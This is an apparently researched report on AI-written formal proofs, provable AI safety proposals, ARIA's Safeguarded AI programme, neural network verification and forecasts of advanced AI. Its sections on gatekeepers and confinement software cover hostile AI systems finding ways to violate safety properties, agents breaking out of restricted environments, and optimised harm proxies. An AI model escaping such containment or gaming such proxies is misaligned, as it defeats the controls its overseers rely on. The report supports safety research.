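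Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents running its Claude model formalized the proof in 11 days. The run began on 7 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library they built on. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement.

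The first attempts had some early success but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can choose their next tasks in parallel. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents can find and reuse it. Tianyi Peng, who led the work, gave no mathematical input beyond occasional remarks about which theorem to do soon. The organisation of the work clearly mattered a good deal, as did the model.

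The run produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At an assumed $25 per million, these would cost $150,000, plus the cost of everything the agents read. This is probably less than the cost of employing one specialist for a year.

Buzzard told interviewers that the result contains no new mathematics, since Wiles had already proved the theorem. The agents followed a simplified published version of Wiles's argument. Programs rarely come with a written proof to follow, although proving them correct usually takes much shallower reasoning.

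### The finite simple groups in 24 days

A group, in mathematics, is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians needed roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles to prove that their list of these groups was complete. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that put this proof into Lean in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines of code.

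The work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the agents had to depart from the published literature, besides many typos and missing conditions. In the most serious case, a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was flawed, and the team had to find another. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, yet the checker still revealed problems that were not common knowledge.

People did more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. Even if all of them had worked for the full 24 days, the total would be only about two person-years, not counting any preparation. The seL4 proof and its tools took about 20 person-years.

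### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

A fuzz test runs software on many random inputs and reports any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, turned these tests into proofs for 123 libraries.

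EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 compiled test programs. Each proof establishes that one program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A file of that size contains about 512 million bits, so there are about 2<sup>512,000,000</sup> possible inputs, far too many to test. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

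Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). According to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Kleppmann puts the seL4 proof at 23 lines per line of C in the kernel (about 27 counting only verified lines), and a line of C usually compiles into several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore probably much longer than human ones, and they establish a weaker property.

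That property resembles the one Astrée checks, the absence of run-time errors. Nobody had to write a specification for each library, because the fuzz tests already supplied one. But Astrée's designers had to adapt it to each new family of programs, while Claude dealt with 123 libraries that no one had written with verification in mind.

The guarantee has large gaps:

- A library can return a wrong answer without crashing.
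- The proofs cover only the functions that the fuzz tests call.
- They assume a single thread, no dynamic linking (loading other libraries while the program runs) and hardware that works as specified.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors. A server with an x86 processor runs different instructions, which the proofs do not cover.

In some cases Claude had to patch the library before it could prove anything, so those proofs apply only to users who install the patch. The 123 libraries are only the successes, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

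Users may benefit more from the bug fixes than from the proofs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a separate experiment, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This is a stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash, and it was possible because there was a standard to check the code against.

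### Signal's encryption and x86 programs

Three weeks later, Google published proofs about libsignal, widely used software that is the main implementation of the Signal protocol for encrypted messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes the system of AI agents that verified it. The proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. They apply to the Arm machine instructions of the unmodified code.

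An agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searched for proofs without help. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read, but anyone relying on the result must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, roughly three times the size of seL4's C code. The processor description can be reused for other programs.

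The x86 processors in most servers and many personal computers have a more complicated instruction set. At the end of October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including its standard C library. The companies used leading AI models guided by human experts, and described the work as the first result of a continuing project.

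### What benchmarks add

The projects above chose their own targets, so they do not show how often AI fails. Benchmarks measure this better, although their problems are mostly small. In September 2025 Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published 12,504 specifications and asked off-the-shelf models to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. This order is expected, since Dafny automates more of each proof, but the three sets of problems also differed. On an older Dafny benchmark, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, so all three figures are probably well out of date.

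A 2026 evaluation of Claude on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, also tested whether it could write specifications. According to ScienceToStartup's summary, Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but the benchmark's scoring, which depends on whether a specification is equivalent to a reference version, accepted only 81.3%. The gap suggests that at this level, judging a specification automatically has become harder than writing one.

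In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a new result in financial mathematics while he was on holiday. Three weeks later he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines in Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4. That is half the length of seL4's proof. He used a consumer subscription and mostly encouraged the model to keep going. He knows Isabelle very well but calls himself clueless about the mathematics, so he cannot judge that side of the work.

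Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, found that the agent could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Traytel's account suggests that experts now have much less managing to do.

### Which phase has shrunk?

Of the four ideas described above, seL4 would have gained most from AI provers, because most of the work went into the proof and the tools for it. The other three were delayed mainly by problems other than proofs. For example, model checking needed decision diagrams and faster computers, and abstract interpretation needed ways to eliminate false alarms. AI might have helped with the false alarms too, because the analyser counts them after every change, and that count would guide an AI nearly as well as a proof checker's result.

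Even if AI had removed the research phases completely, the uptake phases of 6 to 19 years would have remained.

The best reason to expect faster uptake is that AI can now verify existing machine code. A company that wants seL4's guarantees has to rebuild its product around a new kernel, whereas verifying libsignal required no changes from Signal's programmers or users. Libsignal counts as a first industrial use under the definition used for the earlier cases, because the researchers applied the method to a real product. Counting from 2020, when Polu and Sutskever of OpenAI published an early system in which a language model wrote machine-checked proofs, this took six years, compared with eight for model checking.

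Routine use would require developers to make such proofs a normal part of each release. The announcements from 2026 don't show that yet, and they present the work as research. The closest to a product built on AI-written proofs is Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language and verified in Lean. It runs on six kinds of processor and supports every algorithm that a widely used Python library needs. The proofs also let its developers use very aggressive optimisations, because any mistake would make a proof fail. But the developers still call the library experimental.

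### Who checks the specification?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to the models of the system that proofs rely on. Their example is a run in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to formalise some of the company's own code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run can't establish that the code is correct, because the AI also chose what to model and what to prove. Their company sells verification services and so benefits if human judgement is valued, but their reasoning is sound.

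The difficulty is greatest where no standard exists. OpenNET reports that, in one experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. To check whether the description was right, the researchers compared the new interpreter with the usual one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. Like any testing, this comparison may miss rare faults.

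Human sign-off is another option. gasstationmanager has set up VibeRegistry, a public list of AI-written proofs where an automatic check confirms each proof and experts can approve its specification. But at 100 lines an hour, one expert would need 260 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof.

### Changing code and certification

AI should greatly reduce the work of repairing proofs after code changes. Repairing the proofs after one small change to seL4 took its team about a person-year. An agent can start on the repair as soon as the code changes. If repairs come to take little enough work, the usual advice to verify only code that seldom changes will matter less.

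Proofs about machine code have their own maintenance problem. A new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source code, and the old proof may then no longer apply. The proofs are also too long for people to realistically repair by hand, so developers depend on continued access to a capable model. Nobody has yet kept one of the 2026 proofs up to date through years of releases, so we don't know how much work that takes.

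Certification could be slower to change, because faster proof writing does little to speed up the committees that revise standards. The aviation industry took six years to revise its software standard. In principle, a regulator need not trust the AI, only the checker, the specification and the description of the processor.

### More code but not many more releases

Ordinary programming gives an idea of what can happen when AI speeds up only one stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

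The study is not about proofs, and some of the extra coding may have improved quality without adding releases. But a verified program also has to go through review, integration and release before anyone benefits. If proof work takes half of a ten-month project and AI makes it 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five months.

The speed of human review already limits security research. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. Proofs avoid part of this problem because a computer checks them, but each library's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the patches that come with them.

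*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders support verifying small, widely used programs (under 200,000 lines), and only with a concrete plan for getting the verified code adopted. It also recommends investing in tools that fit into developers' normal work.

### Kleppmann's prediction and the objections

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering "in the foreseeable future". His main argument is that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so companies reasonably put up with the bugs. If AI makes proofs far cheaper, verification could become the less expensive option. He also argues that AI increases demand for proofs, because people would rather see a proof that AI-written code is correct than review all of it themselves. The next day, Willison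 (2025) added that language models make verification languages easier to use, and cited a March 2025 JetBrains study with promising results in Dafny, Nagini and Verus.

The part about cost has held up very well. Kleppmann wrote that a human specialist still had to guide the process and that full automation might take a few years. Within a year, agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem with very little guidance.

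Whether verification will become mainstream is less clear. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the next challenge, but thought it would be far easier than writing proofs. That is true of a sorting function or a compression format, where the specification is short and the code is complicated. Much commercial software is harder to specify, because customers often don't know exactly what they want. A precise description of an online shop's behaviour, including its database, payment provider and every browser, might also be as long as the program itself, so programmers would have two long documents to get right.

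By his own account, users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs, so a company may still have little reason to pay for proofs even if they get cheaper. AI also makes testing cheaper, and a manager who can get thousands of new tests within hours may not see why the product needs a proof.

Attackers may give developers the reason to adopt formal verification. Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. When almost anyone can find and exploit a bug cheaply, leaving it in the code becomes riskier, above all in widely used components such as cryptographic libraries and file parsers. These components also have the clearest specifications, so Kleppmann's prediction will probably come true for them long before it does for online shops.

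## What could provable AI safety research yield if its main aim fails?

Even if nobody manages to prove that advanced AI is safe, the attempt could still produce verified software, more secure hardware, better proof tools, and guarantees for small or narrow AI systems. Some of these are already in products, but provable AI safety research contributed little to them. The results that depend most on this research exist only as proposals or early prototypes.

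### What the proponents want to prove

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof of safety. People would write the safety specification with help from AI, and AI systems would write the programs and the proofs. The hardware would check each proof and block any program without a valid one.

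The two researchers expect that most programs deployed this way would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would learn a task, and another AI system would then extract the method as ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that does the same. His group then proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers.

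Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of such AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, and a powerful hostile AI may find it. But a proof can be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that nobody could rely on such a system when an adversary can fake the evidence.

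Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three components. A water tank controlled by an AI system shows how they fit together:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. Each minute the water rises by the inflow that the AI chooses and falls by whatever the town uses, which may be anything from 0 to 3 centimetres.
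- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Here the water must stay below 100 centimetres for the next ten minutes.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks the AI's plan against everything the model allows. If the water is at 60 centimetres and the AI proposes an inflow of 5 centimetres a minute, the level could reach 110, so the verifier rejects the plan. At 3 centimetres a minute it can't rise above 90, so the verifier accepts.

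The model needs only a range for how much water the town will use, for the same reason that intervals are enough in abstract interpretation. But if heavy rain also fills the tank and the model leaves rain out, the guarantee no longer holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute, this lower bound is 99.999% over ten minutes but only 59% over a year.

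They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much possible behaviour it hasn't covered. From level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to develop mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" made of the three components would stand between a powerful AI and the outside world. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in this way. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA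 funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

That November, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. He expected many of the capabilities they were meant to develop to appear soon anyway, because AI had improved so fast.

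In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of physical applications and put the £18 million into the mathematical tools instead. Nora Ammann took over that year from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, events had disproved the idea that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper doesn't protect against people who run a similar model without one. In the programme's May 2026 plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

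The applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for security-critical software good enough for real products, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week for an independent red team to attack the result, and one week for review. ARIA has since announced eight projects with £22 million between them, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

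ARIA said it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and international agreement looks unlikely. It did not report that the mathematics had failed. But its money for applications now goes mainly to secure software, which would be useful even if the main aim fails, rather than to demonstrating that aim in full.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure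 from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is even harder. Dickson claims that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Ammann answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in early 2025. She argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a sound program analyser raises false alarms. She admits the test is too hard for current technology.

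In a comment on her reply, Omohundro suggests a much easier approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine can make nothing else. That turns a question about biology into one about software and hardware. The proof would not stop somebody from joining permitted fragments together afterwards, unless the board had accounted for this when it drew up the list.

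Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because those predictions may be inside a network that nobody can audit. A guarantee also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. But current physics is extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers operate, so missing facts about people and places are a much more likely source of error.

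### Harm, huge networks and the wrong machine

Even with a perfect model, the verifier would still need a definition of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept and warn that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a powerful AI optimises for it.

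Ammann recommends limiting her approach to well-understood systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots. Engineers can list the states these systems should avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), is far too large for current tools to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but the gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to verify the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world.

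Dickson also asks how a machine's owner can know that it is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication by tamper-resistant hardware, which is itself one of the unfinished by-products of this research.

Some of Dickson's criticism applies only to the bolder proposal. He says that advocates mostly hope for failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, who now works at ARIA, replied that the 2024 paper requires only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, do write of AI that provably cannot do certain things. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, and the results of 2026 confirm this. He doubted that it would help much with models of the physical world before superintelligence arrived, and proofs about software provide little evidence on that question.

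A general guarantee that a powerful AI will not cause serious harm therefore looks out of reach for now, and Ammann does not promise one. She wants to contain dangerous AI systems while still getting useful answers from them. One commenter on her reply complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the idea is feasible, but about the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, although the commenter noted that different people often make the two arguments.

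### How far each payoff has come

Most payoffs have an ordinary version and a more demanding version that the AI safety proposals call for. The ordinary version is nearly always more developed.

| Payoff | Ordinary version | Stage | Version for AI safety | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cryptography | Verified cryptographic functions in browsers | Routine use | Verified software that runs or contains AI systems | Research projects |
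| Hardware | Security chips in phones | Routine use | Devices with proofs that cover physical tampering | First publication |
| Proof tools and languages | Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle | First industrial use | A common language for software, physics and uncertainty | In development |
| Narrow controllers | Mathematical guarantees for conventional controllers | Routine use | Guarantees for neural controllers | Research tools |
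| Neural networks | Proofs about small networks | First working tool | Proofs about large language models | No working tool |

**Software and cryptography.** Firefox has used verified cryptographic code since 2017 and Chrome since 2018, and AI has since made larger proofs possible. ARIA's call for proposals also mentions the software that runs trained AI models, but its first projects could not start before September 2026. Verifying this software could make it harder for thieves to steal a model or for an AI agent to break out of a restricted environment. Many attacks would still be possible, since ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as tricking employees or compromising suppliers.

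**Hardware.** Chip makers routinely verify a circuit's logic, but an attacker with physical access can heat a chip, cut its wires or disturb its power supply. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX, protected areas of a processor that guard secret keys. Neither has a proof of security against all attacks, and in 2018 researchers extracted secrets from SGX with an attack called Foreshadow. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices with sensors that provably detect every physically possible attack in time to erase the keys, which they list as an unsolved problem. Even the logic is harder to reason about than it should be, because the only descriptions of some processors' instructions are ambiguous prose documents hundreds of pages long.

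**Proof tools and specification languages.** Real systems mix software, physical processes, chance and sometimes neural networks, and engineers now describe these in separate languages. ARIA is funding a common language, along with a database in which many AI agents can work on models and proofs at once. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases, which led to the database language SQL. The first commercial SQL database went on sale in 1979, nine years after the paper. In May 2026, ARIA's language was still in development and did not yet have a first working tool.

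**Narrow controllers.** Suppose a controller halves a temperature error every minute, while outside disturbances add at most 1 degree. An error of at most 10 degrees will be at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 degrees a minute later, so an error that starts between −10 and 10 degrees stays within that range. The range is a certificate, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. Astrée's designers used the same idea to enclose the outputs of a digital filter in an ellipse.

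A neural controller rarely follows a rule as simple as halving the error. Researchers can train a second network to act as the certificate, but they must then prove it valid for every state in the range. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes work on such certificates at the University of Birmingham.

Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the neural controller by giving it a simple backup. In the tank example, the backup would shut off the inflow. The neural controller may stay in control only while a monitor can show that the backup could still prevent an overflow if it took over at the next step. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this kind of design in the 1990s, and Ammann's proposal relies on a version of it.

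### Neural network verification since Reluplex

Many neural networks are made of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

The output is a + b, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Interval analysis shows that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, but this only bounds their sum at 2, so the proof fails. The proof succeeds if we split it into two cases. When x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is negative, a is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

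Every extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2<sup>300</sup> of them, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, which avoids most of this work. It extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20. Reluplex proved several properties of these networks and found a counterexample to another.

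| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Pulina and Tacchella publish an early method for very small networks |
| 2017 | Reluplex verifies properties of the collision-avoidance networks |
| 2018 | Researchers at ETH Zurich apply abstract interpretation to neural networks |
| 2019 | Katz, Barrett and colleagues publish Marabou, the successor to Reluplex |
| 2020 | Researchers hold the first competition for neural network verifiers |
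| 2021 | α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses graphics processors, wins the competition |
| 2023 | Europe's aviation safety agency and Collins Aerospace publish a joint study |

The best tools can now handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. They mostly prove that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. This property is easy to state precisely, but proving it doesn't show that the original answer was right, and the proof doesn't apply to other pictures. The collision-avoidance networks had only about 13,000 parameters each, so a language model with three billion is more than 200,000 times as large.

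Rounding is another problem. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof is worthless if it treats a computer's arithmetic as exact. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct inputs that fooled networks which verifiers had declared safe.

There is no well-documented case of a regulator certifying an aircraft or a car based on a proof about a neural network. The 2023 study examined how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, but it was not itself an approval. Nine years after Reluplex, and 16 after the 2010 paper, neural network verification has working tools and industrial trials but no clear routine use.

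### Which payoffs would come anyway?

Verified cryptography did not need provable AI safety research, because both browsers adopted it at least five years before Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal. Makers of phones and payment systems have their own reasons to improve security chips. AI companies are already developing systems that write proofs, and part of Dalrymple's own programme was cancelled partly because he expected much of this to happen anyway.

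Neural network verification also grew out of program verification and aviation safety years before the proposals of 2023 and 2024. But the fields overlap. Barrett helped invent Reluplex and later co-wrote the 2024 paper, so it isn't always clear which programme should get credit for a result.

For these payoffs, safety funding can still change what gets done first. Companies might verify a widely used file parser before the software that confines an AI agent, and ARIA can pay somebody to verify the confinement software sooner. But AI companies also want to protect their models from theft and avoid accidents with their agents, so they would probably do some of this work themselves.

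ARIA's common modelling language depends more on safety funding, because engineers in each industry can manage with their own languages and few companies would pay for years of abstract mathematics to unite them. ARIA's research on how the people affected by an AI system could agree on its safety specification also depends more on that funding.

Of the possible by-products, hardware for checking international agreements on AI probably depends most on provable AI safety research. Ammann suggests that a data centre's operator could use such hardware to prove to outsiders that it had not used more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing anything else about the model. Ordinary customers don't need this hardware. It would also have to withstand tampering by the government that owns the data centre, which is much harder than protecting a phone from a thief.

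## Could those payoffs arrive in time if advanced AI comes soon?

A payoff arrives in time if people are using it before AI systems can cause the harm it guards against. Proofs about widely used software libraries can partly meet that test even if the shortest current forecasts for advanced AI are right, because most of the research behind them is done. Tamper-proof hardware for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI probably can't arrive in time unless governments slow AI development or progress turns out much slower than recent measurements suggest.

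### What counts as in time

Each harm has its own deadline, which may fall before or after any general AI milestone. The deadline for file parsers and cryptographic libraries has partly passed, since language models already find most of the vulnerabilities in a demanding benchmark. Software that confines AI agents has to be ready before an agent both can break out of ordinary confinement and has some tendency to try. Hardware that checks limits on training has to be in data centres before the training runs that an agreement would limit.

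Formal methods research can still be useful if its results arrive late. If attackers would otherwise exploit a library for ten years, a proof that arrives after two still prevents most of the damage. But if a thief copies an AI model, the owner can't make it secret again, and verified software that arrives a month later protects only future models.

### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the doubling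 continues, they will reach 167 hours, a working month, in another nine and a half months.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly casts doubt on the early part of the trend, since today's horizons are far above 30 minutes.

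These tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't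 judge how strong it was.

The METR report was the biggest single reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, even if it could hire the best people in the world. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They published the update quickly and asked readers to point out mistakes.

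Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is stricter than most. Lee (2026) sets it out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, and contrasts it with the *State of AI Report*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it.

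| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2047 |
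| Panel experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

The experts' date is less certain than it looks. Their median of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and they gave that an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel also answered before METR's November findings, and its forecasts of near-term progress were already too slow. Lee reports that the experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR measured just over 3 hours in May.

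Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to discount the panel's dates, but 18 months is too short a record to tell who is right about 2050.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best recent case for slower progress. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he calculates that the tasks AI completes with 80% reliability are 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the benchmark trend implies. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer. His comparison depends on converting one benchmark score into another, and it includes little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. But even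 if the true gap is a tenth of what he calculates, the benchmarks overstate how much ordinary engineering AI can take over, which matters directly for the uptake of new tools.

### A simple model of the wait

Let R be the length of the research phase in years and A the length of the uptake phase. If AI makes research r times as fast and uptake a times as fast, the wait is

R/r + A/a

If, for example, Redwine and Riddle's mean of 17 years is split into 9.5 years of research and 7.5 years of uptake, speeding up research alone by ten times would cut the wait to about 8.5 years (0.95 + 7.5). If uptake also went three times as fast, the wait would fall to about 3.5 years (0.95 + 2.5).

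| Research speed-up | Uptake speed-up | Years for a new idea | Years if the research is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 | 7.5 |
| 10 times | None | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| None | 3 times | 12 | 2.5 |
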